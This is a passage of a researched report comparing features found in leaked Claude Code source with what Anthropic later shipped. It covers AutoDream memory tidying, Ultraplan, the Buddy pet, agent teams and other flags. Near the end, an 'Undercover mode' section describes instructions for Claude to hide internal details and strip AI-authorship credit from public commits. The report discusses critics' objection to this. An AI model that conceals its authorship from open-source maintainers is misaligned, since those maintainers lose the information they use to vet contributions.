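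Kevin worried mainly that AutoDream would turn guesses into facts. In this account, once enough evidence had built up, a note that a function "might" handle authentication would become a statement that it does. *Inside Claude Code* similarly wrote that AutoDream "resolves speculations". The leaked prompt contains no such instruction. Its closest rule is to replace relative dates with absolute ones, which may be where the idea came from.

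The agent could still make this mistake without being told to. A language model that merges two notes may drop a "probably" or, as *How Claude Dreams* warns, add a detail that was in neither. The agent can also introduce an error when it follows the rule about dates. If it misjudges when Claude wrote "yesterday", it turns a vague note into a precise but wrong one that looks more trustworthy. Claude Code now records when Claude last wrote many of its memory files, which makes that error easier to avoid.

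The agent can also delete something useful. Claude is not supposed to save anything it could work out from the code, and according to *How Claude Dreams*, AutoDream should remove such notes when it finds them. For example, a note might record that a program waits two seconds before each payment because the bank's server rejects faster requests. The delay is visible in the code, but the reason may not be. If the agent deletes the whole note as redundant, someone is more likely to remove the delay later.

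*How Claude Dreams* argues that such errors are tolerable because the next run examines the same files and may correct them. That is plausible when the evidence is still available, as when a note disagrees with the code, but a deleted detail is much less likely to be restored. The next run has no note pointing to the missing detail, and its instructions discourage searching the transcripts without a specific reason. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after a set period, so there may eventually be nothing left to search.

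The strongest safeguard was the limit on what the agent could edit, since a bad run could damage the notes but not the project. Users could also correct the plain-text notes by hand. But Kevin was right that users did not approve the changes first and had no obvious way to undo them. The code does have a "rollback" function, but in the copy in *source dump of claude code* it resets only the lock file, not the notes. By May 2026 an outside developer was offering *cc-janitor*, a tool that backs up the memory files and can restore them after a run.

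### In use before the leak

AutoDream was already in the public version of Claude Code before March 31. It was controlled by a runtime flag, "tengu_onyx_plover", so its code went out to every user. openhouse's *Dream Logic*, online by March 23, describes how someone took apart version 2.1.81, released before the leaked version, and found the prompt, the thresholds and the lock. Sawers reported on the feature on March 26, after users noticed an AutoDream switch in the /memory menu.

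For many users the switch did nothing. 灯里/iku's read "off · never", and the user could not turn it on because Anthropic controlled access from its servers. *Claude Code Memory 2.0*, however, advertises a live demonstration on version 2.1.87 that reduced 20 contradictory files to 7 in under two minutes. *Claude Code /dream* (March 29, 2026) said the automatic version was not yet live for most users. Anthropic was probably testing AutoDream on a limited number of accounts, so the lists that called it unreleased were wrong about those users.

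The demonstration is the only known measurement of AutoDream. It shows that the agent can shorten a set of notes quickly, but not whether the seven files were accurate or whether Claude worked better with them. The files may have been prepared for the video, because the page refers to "months of contradictions" but dates auto memory to February 26, only about a month before that version.

灯里/iku also compared AutoDream with *Sleep-time Compute*, a 2025 paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and the company Letta. They had a model study material before anyone asked about it, which cut the computation needed to answer questions to about a fifth on two sets of math problems. The result has little bearing on AutoDream, because the researchers' model prepared for future questions, whereas AutoDream reorganized old notes. 灯里/iku acknowledged that there is no evidence Anthropic drew on the paper.

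### What happened to memory tidying

The gradual rollout was still under way in May, when StudioMeyer's *Auto-Dream (Claude Code)* described a feature that only some accounts had. Anthropic is not known to have announced a general release, and as of late November its guide to Claude Code's memory did not mention AutoDream. That omission does not prove that Anthropic withdrew the feature, which had run without documentation before.

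The guide does describe a simpler way to do part of this job. After Claude writes to the index, Claude Code checks the file's size. If the file is close to the limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to shorten it by merging or dropping outdated entries and moving details into topic files. If it is over the limit, Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index. This happens during an ordinary session, without a background agent, but a small index full of contradictions would not trigger it.

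Anthropic released a closer counterpart for a different product, Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs developers' agents on Anthropic's servers. *Claude Managed Agents* dates the service's memory feature to April 23. Anthropic announced "dreaming" as a research preview at its Code with Claude conference on May 6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Developers had to request access.

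Dreaming has the same purpose as AutoDream but handles the notes more cautiously. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer supplies an existing set of notes and between 1 and 100 past sessions. The developer can also give instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Claude writes a new, reorganized set and leaves the original untouched, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one if necessary. A job takes from minutes to a few hours.

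When notes conflict, dreaming replaces the outdated entry with the latest value. AutoDream was instructed only to fix the wrong entry. The newer rule is clearer, but it would keep a recent mistake over an older, correct entry. Developers can let dreaming update an agent's memory automatically or review the changes first. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the service logs every change to the notes and can restore earlier versions, which critics had found missing from AutoDream. Anthropic has not said whether dreaming and AutoDream share any code.

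The one published figure for dreaming's effect comes from Harvey, a company that uses Managed Agents for legal drafting. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Harvey's agents completed about six times as many tasks in the company's own tests after they began to remember things such as workarounds for particular file types. A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so the agents must have been finishing at most about one task in six before. Notes about a few recurring obstacles could help such agents a lot, but an agent that already finishes most of its work has far less to gain. Anthropic does not say whether the earlier agents had memory without dreaming or no memory at all, so some of the gain may come from simply keeping notes. Dreaming was still a research preview in mid-November 2026.

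## Ultraplan and Buddy: released in April 2026 and later withdrawn

Ultraplan, a way to plan programming work in the cloud, and Buddy, a virtual pet, are the best test of how well the leaked code predicted Anthropic's releases. Kuberwastaken described both on March 31, and Anthropic released both within a week under the names they had in the code. Unlike most of the counterparts to Kairos, these two were almost certainly the leaked projects themselves. Anthropic removed Buddy after about a week and Ultraplan after about four months.

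### Ultraplan in the leaked code

Claude Code already had a plan mode, in which Claude studies a project and proposes a plan before it changes anything. Planning a large job can occupy the terminal for a while, and the user then has to respond to a long plan in a single message. Ultraplan moved the planning to a Claude Code cloud session, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

In Kuberwastaken's account, Claude Code first identifies a task that needs deep planning. It then starts a cloud session in which Claude Opus 4.6 has up to 30 minutes to write a plan. The terminal checks for a result every three seconds. The user can watch the work in a browser and approve or reject the plan there. After approval, a marker with "TELEPORT_LOCAL" in its name sends the plan back to the terminal.

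A setting named "tengu_ultraplan_model" determined which model Ultraplan used. Its name follows the same pattern as AutoDream's runtime flag, so Anthropic could probably change the model remotely. The mention of Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of which model users would get a few weeks later.

### The April preview

Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026) introduced Ultraplan as a research preview, but some users already had it, as Ahmed's *I Tested Claude Code's Ultra Plan* (2026) reported on a trial of ten prompts on April 5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Ultraplan feature moves task planning to the cloud*, the feature required Claude Code 2.1.91 or later. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates that version to April 2 and first mentions Ultraplan on April 10. The part of Ultraplan that ran on the user's computer was therefore probably included, unannounced, in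 the public version of Claude Code two days after the leak.

Users also needed an account for Claude Code on the web and a project on GitHub. Ultraplan did not work for customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, presumably because the planning ran on Anthropic's own cloud service. At first, users had to set up a cloud environment on the website before starting. From April 10, Claude Code created one on the first run.

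Claude Almanac's *Ultraplan*, a third-party guide that seems to follow Anthropic's documentation closely, lists three ways to start the feature. The user could type /ultraplan followed by a request, include the word "ultraplan" anywhere in a normal request, or let Claude write a plan locally and then choose to refine it in the cloud. The first two opened a confirmation box, which made sense at least for the keyword, since someone might type it without meaning to start Ultraplan.

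Anthropic's example was a request to "migrate the auth service from sessions to JWTs". The auth service is the part of a website that signs people in. With sessions, the server keeps a record of who has signed in. With JWTs, each user's browser holds a signed token, and the server only has to check the signature. The migration is worth planning carefully because a mistake could lock every customer out.

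A developer who typed that request and confirmed it would get the terminal back immediately, with a status line showing that Claude was studying the code. If Claude had a question, such as whether to keep current customers signed in, the status would change to "ultraplan needs your input", and the developer would open a link to answer in the browser. The status would change again when the plan was ready.

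In the browser, the developer could highlight any passage and comment on it, react to a section with an emoji, or jump between sections from an outline. For example, if a plan used tokens that lasted 24 hours, the developer could highlight that line and comment that a thief could use a stolen token for a whole day. Claude could then revise the plan to use tokens that expire after 15 minutes and renew automatically. The developer could request as many revisions as they liked. In the terminal, they would have had to describe which part of the plan they objected to, which is tedious when a plan has a dozen sections.

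The developer then chose where Claude would carry out the plan. If the developer approved it for the cloud, Claude wrote the code in the same cloud session, and the developer could review the changes and open a pull request from the browser. The developer could instead "teleport" the plan back to the terminal, which suited a project whose tests needed a database that only the developer's computer could reach. Claude Code then closed the cloud session so that two copies of Claude would not work on the same job. In the terminal, the developer could continue the current conversation, start a new one containing only the plan, or save the plan to a file without starting work.

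Ultraplan could return its result to the terminal only if the terminal was still waiting for it. Ultraplan also disconnected Remote Control, the feature for controlling a session from another device, because both used the same web interface.

### What the leak got right about Ultraplan

| Part of the design | Leaked code, according to Kuberwastaken | Research preview |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Claude Code identifies a task that needs deep planning | The user types a command or keyword, or sends an existing plan |
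| Where Claude plans | A cloud session with Opus 4.6 | A cloud session in plan mode |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | Not in Anthropic's announcement |
| Review in the browser | Watch, then approve or reject | Comment on passages, ask for revisions, then approve |
| After approval | The plan returns to the terminal | The plan returns to the terminal, or Claude carries it out in the cloud |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. Even the unusual word "teleport" appears in both the leaked code and the menu that users saw.

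Kuberwastaken's largest omission is the set of browser features, including comments, emoji reactions and an outline, which Anthropic treated as a main selling point. A reader of the leaked code could see the terminal waiting for an approved plan, but not the web page where the user approved it. Kuberwastaken also did not mention that the plan could be carried out in the cloud, although the marker's name suggested this, since there would be less reason to label a plan as going to the "local" machine if it could not go anywhere else.

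Kuberwastaken wrote that Claude Code picks the task, but gave no code for that step. The difference in how a session starts may come from a misreading of the code, or Anthropic may have dropped automatic starts before the release.

The 30-minute limit also misled people about what the feature was for. Kuberwastaken put it in a heading, which made Ultraplan sound like a way to get much deeper thinking, but the limit was only a maximum, and most jobs may have finished long before it. Claude Fast, a website of Claude Code guides, repeated the half hour and Opus 4.6 in its description of the released version, but it also drew on the leaked code, so this is weak evidence that the released version kept them. According to The Decoder, Thariq, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that Ultraplan used roughly as many tokens as ordinary plan mode. If so, a typical plan involved about as much work as before,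 and the main changes were where Claude did that work and how the user reviewed it.

No one known to have read the leaked code found a release date for Ultraplan. Anyone predicting the release order from the number of references to each feature in the code would have expected Kairos first.

### The removal in August

Anthropic removed Ultraplan in version 2.1.222 on August 4, 2026. The changelog entry read only "Removed ultraplan feature" (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) counted the removal as one of the release's two breaking changes, meaning changes that could disrupt existing use of the program. Anthropic's weekly digest for August 3–7 listed the removal last under "Other wins" (Anthropic, 2026).

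Anthropic's *Ultraplan is no longer available*, the page that replaced the guide, lists the command, the keyword and the option to refine a local plan in the cloud as removed. It recommends ordinary plan mode for planning on the user's computer, or a cloud session for planning and reviewing in a browser. It also states that Anthropic may change or remove research previews "based on feedback". Because this applies to every preview, it does not establish that users complained about Ultraplan or ignored it. No known statement from Anthropic gives a more specific reason.

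Overlap with other features is a plausible explanation for Ultraplan's removal. By August, users could start a cloud session from the terminal with "claude --cloud", and two days after the removal Anthropic added a hint to cloud sessions on how to continue them in the terminal. Users could therefore do manually much of what Ultraplan had done automatically. Anthropic was still interested in running heavy jobs in the cloud, since it was still changing /ultrareview, a command for reviewing code in the cloud, in late October.

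Ultraplan's mechanism worked as the leaked code described, but the feature lasted only four months. The code could not have shown that it would be so short-lived, because even Anthropic had to release Ultraplan to find out whether enough people would prefer it to plain plan mode.

### Buddy, a pet beside the prompt

Buddy was a creature drawn in text characters, five lines tall and twelve characters wide, that sat next to the input box. Claude Fast's *Claude Buddy* lists 18 species, including a duck, an axolotl, a ghost, a cactus and a mushroom. The user typed "/buddy" to hatch the pet and "/buddy pet" to make hearts float above it. It occasionally commented on the session in a speech bubble, which the user could mute. The code included instructions for Claude to treat the pet as a separate watcher and to keep out of the way when the user spoke to it by name.

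Each pet had a rarity, a species, a style of eyes, possibly a hat, and scores from 0 to 100 for debugging, patience, chaos, wisdom and snark. All of this looked random but depended entirely on the user's account:

1. The program combined the account's ID with a fixed piece of text, "friend-2026-401", and turned the result into a number.
2. It used that number as the starting point for a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same starting point.
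3. It used the generator's output to choose each of the pet's features in turn.

The same account therefore always got the same pet. The program repeated the calculation in every session and ignored any conflicting saved values, so users could not get a rarer pet by editing a file. It saved only the pet's name, personality and hatch date. A language model made up the name and personality at hatching, so they could not be worked out from the account.

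Once the code was public, anyone could run the same calculation. According to Claude Fast, websites where users could look up their future pet appeared within hours of the leak, before Anthropic had released the pets.

### The odds of the rarest pet

Kuberwastaken, Claude Fast and Learn Claude Agent Engineering Lab give the same odds for the five rarity levels. Kuberwastaken and Claude Fast also report that any pet had a separate 1% chance of being "shiny", with a rainbow shimmer. The table shows how many pets of each kind these odds would produce among 10,000 accounts.

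| Rarity | Chance | Expected pets | Expected shiny pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Uncommon | 25% | 2,500 | 25 |
| Rare | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Epic | 4% | 400 | 4 |
| Legendary | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The chance of a shiny legendary pet is 1% of 1%, or one account in 10,000. If all 18 species were equally likely at every rarity level, one account in 180,000 would have a shiny legendary duck.

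That last figure assumes that the program chose species and rarity separately, and the early readings disagree on this. Learn Claude Agent Engineering Lab shows code with a separate step for each. Kuberwastaken assigned every species to a single rarity level, but its list of species is probably wrong. The code stored each name as numbers, one for each letter, so readers had to decode them, and none of Kuberwastaken's names match Claude Fast's. Claude Fast prints the code for one of the names, and a user later described a common rabbit, a species on Claude Fast's list but not on Kuberwastaken's. Kuberwastaken also gave the 0.01% chance to one particular legendary species. Its list has two legendary species, so the chance of getting that one should have been about half as large.

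According to Claude Fast, each pet's best score was a minimum set by its rarity, plus 50, plus a random amount, capped at 100. The minimum for a legendary pet was 50, so every legendary pet had at least one perfect score. Claude Fast's example, a shiny legendary dragon named Dagmar, had a chaos score of 100.

### One week in April

Both detailed readings found a "teaser" period from April 1 to April 7, but Kuberwastaken reported a full launch in May, while Claude Fast wrote that the command would become permanently available on April 8. Claude Fast's version is somewhat better supported, because Claude Fast named the function that controlled availability, "isBuddyLive", and Kuberwastaken did not show the code behind the May date.

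Anthropic released the Buddy pet on April 1 in version 2.1.89. The last line of that day's release notes read "/buddy is here for April 1st". According to Claude Fast, users needed a Pro subscription. The leak had revealed the surprise a day early, with the correct release date.

Whether the pet would stay was less clear. Claude Fast guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that it would, arguing that it was too well made to be a throwaway joke. It pointed to Buddy's five source files, protection against cheating and carefully balanced scores. Users were already asking for more, including a system in which pets would evolve. The work showed that somebody at Anthropic cared about Buddy, but they could have put that care into a joke meant to last a week.

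The pet was gone in version 2.1.97, which Anthropic's changelog dates to April 8, the day after the teaser period ended. Users who typed /buddy got the error "Unknown skill: buddy". The changelog entry for that version does not mention Buddy, although Anthropic had listed the removal of two other commands, /tag and /vim, four days earlier.

The dates in the code matched what happened at the start of April, but nothing after that. If Claude Fast read the code correctly, Anthropic removed the command on the day it was due to become permanent. A joke meant to last a week would normally have an end date in its code. Here only the teaser seems to have had one, which suggests that in late March at least some people at Anthropic expected the pet to stay. They may have changed their minds after the leak, or they may always have intended to remove it in a later version.

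### The protest

Users complained on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. Issue 46011 was titled "Bring back /buddy — you took my friend away". Claude Buddy Checker's *How to Keep Your Claude Buddy Forever* (2026), a page on a fan site, quotes several comments. One user mourned a pet named Wobbleaux, which had kept them company while they programmed at 2 a.m. Another wrote that Burrow, their common rabbit with a snark score of 4, noticed things both they and Claude had missed.

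Another user argued that keeping the pets would cost Anthropic nothing because their comments did not count toward users' limits. But if a model on Anthropic's servers wrote the comments, leaving them out of the limits meant that Anthropic paid for them.

The only known account of Anthropic's reply comes from the same fan site, which reports that Anthropic confirmed Buddy was a limited-time April Fools' feature and closed the issues as "not planned", a GitHub label for requests that a project does not intend to act on. The site is not entirely reliable; for example, it dates the removal to April 10, which may be when many users noticed. But the reported reply is consistent with Anthropic's release note, which tied the pet to April 1.

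On another page, Claude Buddy Checker guessed that Buddy was most likely withdrawn because business customers had objected to cartoon animals appearing during client demonstrations, but it quoted no such customer. Buddy was an April joke, which is enough to explain its withdrawal, although both reasons may have played a part.

The protest was heartfelt but fairly small. The fan site counted three GitHub issues in the first 48 hours, while a volunteer project to bring the pets back collected 136 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The project had seven contributors and ran the pet as a separate program connected to Claude Code, so that Claude Code updates would not break it. The project soon let users keep several pets at once, which the original had not. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI's competing coding agent, Codex, had also gained pets.

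The fan site also suggested going back to version 2.1.94 and turning off updates, which kept the original pet. Users who did this did not get Anthropic's April 9 fix for a flaw in how Claude Code checked commands for safety. The flaw could have allowed harmful code to run without the user's approval.

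## Other flagged features: agent teams, voice, remote control and staff-only modes

Anthropic released Ultraplan and Buddy in the days after the leak, but several other features on the commentators' lists were already available. By March 31, users could dictate prompts, control a session from a phone and set up teams of agents. The code still contained flags for some of these features, so people who read only the source could easily think the features were unreleased.

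### Coordinator mode and agent teams

Claude Code's main agent could already delegate a task to a subagent, which works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns the result. Coordinator mode would have limited the main agent to managing other agents. According to *Claude Code's Hidden Features*, an environment variable turned the mode on, though the variable could not have worked in a version built without the COORDINATOR_MODE flag.

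The mode divided a job into four phases. If an online shop sometimes charged customers twice, for example, the work might go like this:

1. **Research:** The coordinator starts several workers at once. One reads the payment code, another reads the code for the checkout button and a third looks at the tests.
2. **Synthesis:** The coordinator reads their reports and works out the cause. The button stays active after the first click, and the server accepts the second request.
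3. **Implementation:** The coordinator tells a worker which files to change and how.
4. **Verification:** A worker checks that a double click now produces only one charge.

When a worker finished, it sent the coordinator a message with its status, a summary, the result and the number of tokens it had used, so the coordinator did not have to keep checking.

The coordinator's instructions banned the phrase "based on your findings". A coordinator that tells a worker to "fix the bug based on your findings" has not synthesized the workers' findings itself, and the worker may know only its own part of the problem. The instructions also covered whether to give a new task to an existing worker or start a new one, based on how much of what the existing worker had already read was relevant. *Claude Code Source Leak* puts the whole prompt at about 258 lines and notes that the model decided what to run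 in parallel. The plan's quality therefore depended heavily on the model's judgment.

Anthropic released agent teams as a research preview on February 5, 2026. The user turns the feature on with a setting and asks for teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate is a separate Claude Code session. The lead session adds tasks to a shared list, and teammates can claim them without being assigned them. A teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task.

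Teammates can also send messages to one another, and the user can open any teammate's session to give it instructions. In the shop example, the teammate studying the button could tell the one studying the payment code about the double click directly, whereas in coordinator mode the message would have gone through the coordinator. Direct messages help when the teammates' findings depend on each other, but a team uses far more tokens than a single session. Anthropic recommends one session or ordinary subagents for step-by-step work and edits to the same file.

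When the feature is on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one. The user can have a teammate plan before it edits anything, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without the lead checking it. The usual permission checks still apply to whatever the teammate then edits or runs.

Agent teams are a counterpart to coordinator mode. The two are almost certainly separate features, because the leaked version contained both. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* lists a hidden option, "--teammate-mode", that Anthropic documents as part of agent teams. In October 2026 agent teams were still experimental and off by default. Coordinator mode is not known to have been released under its own name.

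### Voice input

To use voice input, the user types /voice, holds down the space bar and speaks, and the words appear in the prompt. This is dictation only, and none of the sources describes Claude talking back. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* found that voice input required a Claude login and did not work for customers who came through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, because the program sends the audio to a service on claude.ai. Anthropic could switch the feature off for everyone with a runtime flag.

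*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* quotes a code comment describing the speech service as "only reachable in ant builds", meaning versions for Anthropic's staff. But Anthropic's changelog for March 5 lists ten new languages for voice input, for a total of twenty, and two days later users could choose a different key. The comment was probably out of date. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a programmer can release a feature and forget to update them.

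Voice input was in public use at least 26 days before the leak, although a catalog labeled it "unshipped". Anthropic was still fixing details of it in May, and there is no known announcement of its removal.

### Remote control

Remote Control lets a user start a session on a computer and continue it from a phone or browser. Claude still edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, unlike in a cloud session. If Claude needs permission to run a command, the request also appears on the other device.

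The leaked code had 31 files for this connection. According to *Claude Code's Hidden Features*, a session that lost its connection would retry after two seconds, wait longer after each failure (up to two minutes), and give up after ten minutes. The code could also register trusted devices.

Axios correctly noted that this feature was already reaching users. Anthropic added the "claude remote-control" command to the public version on February 24 and expanded access the next day. By March 6, enough people were using it that server load mattered. Connected sessions had been contacting Anthropic's servers every second or two. Anthropic reduced this to once every ten minutes, which cut the load by a factor of about 300.

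*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* found five names for the command in the code, including "sync" and "bridge", and suggested that the team was still choosing one. But "remote-control" had already been the public name for more than a month, so the others were probably shortcuts or leftovers. The same chapter describes CCR_MIRROR, a version with no known release that lets users watch a session without controlling it.

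Anthropic was still developing Remote Control in November 2026. One change that month stopped a connected device from moving a session to a different folder, which limits what someone could do with a stolen phone.

### Computer use

Computer use helps Claude find problems that don't show up in code. For example, if a developer asked Claude to add a "Save" button to a desktop app, the tests could pass even if another part of the window covered it. Claude would find the problem when it opened the app and tried to click the button.

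The flag for this feature was CHICAGO_MCP. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, and "Chicago" appears to be a codename. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* identified the flag's purpose from the surrounding code.

According to Anthropic's weekly digests, computer use came to the Claude desktop app in the week of March 23–27 and to the terminal, as a research preview, in the week of March 30–April 3, which includes the day of the leak. The changelog entries for those days do not mention the feature, so it is unclear whether terminal users got it just before or just after the code became public. Either way, it was an ordinary release already in progress. Anthropic is not known to have announced that the terminal version has left preview or been withdrawn.

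### Workflow scripts

The WORKFLOW_SCRIPTS flag occurs ten times, but code readers said very little about it. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* describes it only as "workflow scripts", and *Claude Code's Hidden Features* calls it "workflow automation". Neither explains what a user would have done with it.

On May 28, 2026, Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows. When a user asks for a workflow, Claude writes a script that divides the job among tens or hundreds of background agents. The user can follow their progress with the /workflows command.

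A script suits large, repetitive jobs. If a company needs to replace an outdated component in 300 files, a coordinator working as described above would have to read 300 reports, which could fill its context window. A script could assign each file to an agent, run the tests, send failures back for another try and give Claude only a summary at the end. But Claude has to foresee most of the steps when it writes the script, whereas a coordinator can change its plan after any report.

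Judging by the names, this may be the leaked project, since both involve workflows and scripts. The day before the announcement, the changelog mentioned changes to a "Workflow tool", so part of the feature was already in the public program. But the published descriptions of the leaked version give too little detail to compare the two, and Anthropic had two months to redesign it.

In that release, using the word "workflow" in a prompt could start a run, which was a problem because programmers use the word often. On May 29, Anthropic added a setting to turn the trigger off, and on June 2 it changed the keyword to "ultracode".

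### Cloud code review

The /ultrareview command sends code changes to Anthropic's servers, where a group of agents looks for bugs. Anthropic's changelog lists the command on April 16, and the company announced the public research preview in its weekly digest the week of April 20–24.

By November 2026 the main command was "/code-review ultra", and Anthropic still called the feature a research preview. A review now works like this:

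1. The user runs the command on a branch (a separate line of work in a project) or on a pull request.
2. Claude Code shows what it will review and the estimated cost, then waits for confirmation.
3. For a branch, it uploads the project to the cloud. For a pull request, the cloud session gets the code from GitHub.
4. Several agents examine the changes in parallel. The system then tries to reproduce each suspected bug independently and drops those it cannot confirm.
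5. The confirmed bugs appear in the user's session, with their locations and explanations, usually within 5 to 15 minutes.

The independent check matters because false alarms take up a reviewer's time. Checking every suspected bug also takes more computing, which may partly explain the price. The first three reviews are free, and each one after that typically costs $5 to $25 on top of the user's subscription. At that price, a team that reviewed 20 pull requests a week would pay $100 to $500 weekly, so Anthropic suggests using this kind of review before merging a substantial change and the ordinary /code-review for everyday work. By default, a branch review can cover at most 500 changed files and 8,000 changed lines.

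The evidence linking /ultrareview to the leak is weak. An article on BestHub, also titled *Inside Claude Code*, reported "Ultra planning and review tools" in the source. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* lists a staff-only command named "bughunter", and Anthropic's digest describes /ultrareview as "a fleet of bug-hunting agents". The similar wording suggests a connection, but no known reading explains what "bughunter" did, and any code reviewer could be described as hunting bugs.

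### The remaining flags

The table below covers the features above and several smaller ones. The dates come from Anthropic's changelog and weekly digests. "By" before a date means the feature was in use on that date and may have come out earlier.

| Flag | What the code showed | First release found, 2026 | Same feature or counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| COORDINATOR_MODE | One agent directs several workers | Agent teams, February 5 | Counterpart |
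| FORK_SUBAGENT | A subagent branches off from the current conversation | Optional setting, April 22 | Same |
| VOICE_MODE | Hold a key to dictate | By March 5 | Same |
| BRIDGE_MODE | Control a session from claude.ai | Remote Control, February 24 | Same |
| CHICAGO_MCP | Claude operates the computer | Desktop app, March 23–27; terminal, March 30–April 3 | Same |
| TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER | A classifier decides which actions need approval | Auto mode, March 23–27 | Same |
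| WORKFLOW_SCRIPTS | Workflow automation, with few details | Dynamic workflows, May 28 | Counterpart, possibly the same |
| No flag identified | Cloud review tools, according to one article | /ultrareview, April 16 | Possible counterpart |
| AUTO_THEME | Change colors automatically | "Auto (match terminal)" theme, April 16 | Probably the same |
| LODESTONE | Links that open Claude Code | Links with a different prefix, by March 25 | Counterpart, possibly the same |
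| SELF_HOSTED_RUNNER | Run sessions on a customer's own machines | By November 3 | Probably the same |
| TEAMMEM | Share Claude's notes among colleagues | None known | Neither |
| WEB_BROWSER_TOOL | A web browser inside Claude Code | None known | Neither |
| ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC | Mislead companies that copy Claude's behavior | Not a user feature | Neither |
| TORCH | A command with no known purpose | None known | Unknown |

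Auto mode was already in research preview the week before the leak, earlier than the comparison of versions 2.1.88 and 2.1.91 suggested. So version 2.1.91 probably widened access to it.

The number of times a flag occurred did not reliably predict what would happen to its feature. SELF_HOSTED_RUNNER occurs once, which *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* took as typical of a prototype or a simple switch, but Anthropic was still maintaining the feature in November. TEAMMEM occurs 51 times and looked fairly complete, but it has no known release. It would have scanned notes for passwords and other secrets before synchronizing them among members of an organization.

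ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC was a defense against distillation, or training one model on another's output. Techzine's *Claude Code leak exposes many of Anthropic's secrets* reports that the feature inserted references to nonexistent tools. A competitor that recorded the traffic to train a model would get bad data.

Nobody could explain the TORCH flag, which occurs once and which *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* lists as a command with an unclear purpose. TEMPLATES is only slightly better understood. One interpretation connects it with sorting tasks into categories and another with starting and replying to something, but neither describes a feature that a user would recognize.

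*Claude Code's Hidden Features* also lists 20 commands available only to Anthropic employees. Many sound like maintenance tools, such as "mock-limits" and "debug-tool-call", while "good-claude" is unexplained. Anthropic released one of the 20, "autofix-pr", to the public in the week of April 6–10. It lets users turn on automatic repairs to a pull request from the terminal. The staff-only label therefore describes access in late March, which Anthropic could change quickly.

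### Undercover mode

Undercover mode was an internal tool meant to stop Claude from revealing company secrets when Anthropic's employees used Claude Code to contribute to public open-source projects. Nothing in the leak suggests that Anthropic planned to offer it to customers.

The mode came on automatically when an employee worked on a project outside Anthropic's list of internal projects, or when the program could not tell which project it was in. Claude was then told that it was working "UNDERCOVER" and should not "blow your cover". Claude Fast's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that Claude could not mention internal codenames, Slack channels, unreleased models or even the name "Claude Code". The program also removed the "Co-Authored-By" line that normally credits Claude in a commit.

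An employee could force the mode on but not off. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* attributes this to the greater risk of leaving it off by mistake, since a codename in a public commit is very hard to take back, while turning the mode on unnecessarily does little harm. The mode's instruction also stayed in place if the employee had turned off Claude Code's other guidance about commits.

Some reports said Undercover Mode was active and others said it was disabled because they described different versions of Claude Code. The mode was enabled in the version for Anthropic's staff. WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* explains that the build process removed the mode's working parts from the public version. Claude Fast's remark that external users had no way to force it off is misleading because those users never had it. The code does not show how often the mode was used or which public contributions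 it affected.

WaveSpeed defends the basic purpose, arguing that an AI agent that has seen internal documents could easily put the name of an unreleased model in a commit message. The risk was real because the names in the instructions included Opus 4.7, which Anthropic did not release until mid-April.

Critics objected that the mode also hid AI authorship from the maintainers who decide whether to accept a contribution. A maintainer might want to check AI-written code more carefully or reject it. Confidentiality does not fully justify hiding this information, because Claude Code is a public product and a line such as "written with Claude Code" would not have revealed a codename. The usual credit line might have named an unreleased model, but Anthropic could have used a generic line instead.

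The objection has limits. Any Claude Code user could remove the credit line in the settings, so maintainers could never rely on it to identify AI-written code. The employee who submitted the code remained responsible for it and could presumably disclose Claude's help by hand. The important difference is that Anthropic made concealment the default for its own staff and gave them no setting to change it.

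Most of the mode's rules fit the confidentiality explanation, but the ban on mentioning AI authorship went further than confidentiality required. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic still used the mode in December 2026, because its working code would not appear in the public version.

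## The app-builder interface called Claude Builder

The evidence for the app builder is a few pictures. On April 12, 2026, X user @hysteresis_x posted a screenshot captioned "Sneak leak at something coming soon to Claude". Sherry (2026), in *Anthropic May Be About to Drop a Vibe-Coding Feature*, quotes the user as describing a "lovable-like feature where you can build full-stack apps easily". A full-stack app includes both what users see and the parts behind it, such as a database, sign-in and hosting. Lovable is a European company whose service builds such apps from written descriptions, a practice known as vibe coding.

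The post spread quickly. RAXXO Studios reported in *Anthropic Is Building a Full-Stack App Builder Inside Claude* that the post had 587 likes and 40 reposts at an early stage. PiunikaWeb later reported 1.4 million views, or about 5.1 million combined with a follow-up post by another account, @marmaduke091.

### A name from the commentators

Geeky Gadgets used the name "Claude Builder" on April 14, in a summary of material from the channel Universe of AI. It wrote that the tool was "referred to as" Claude Builder but did not say who called it that.

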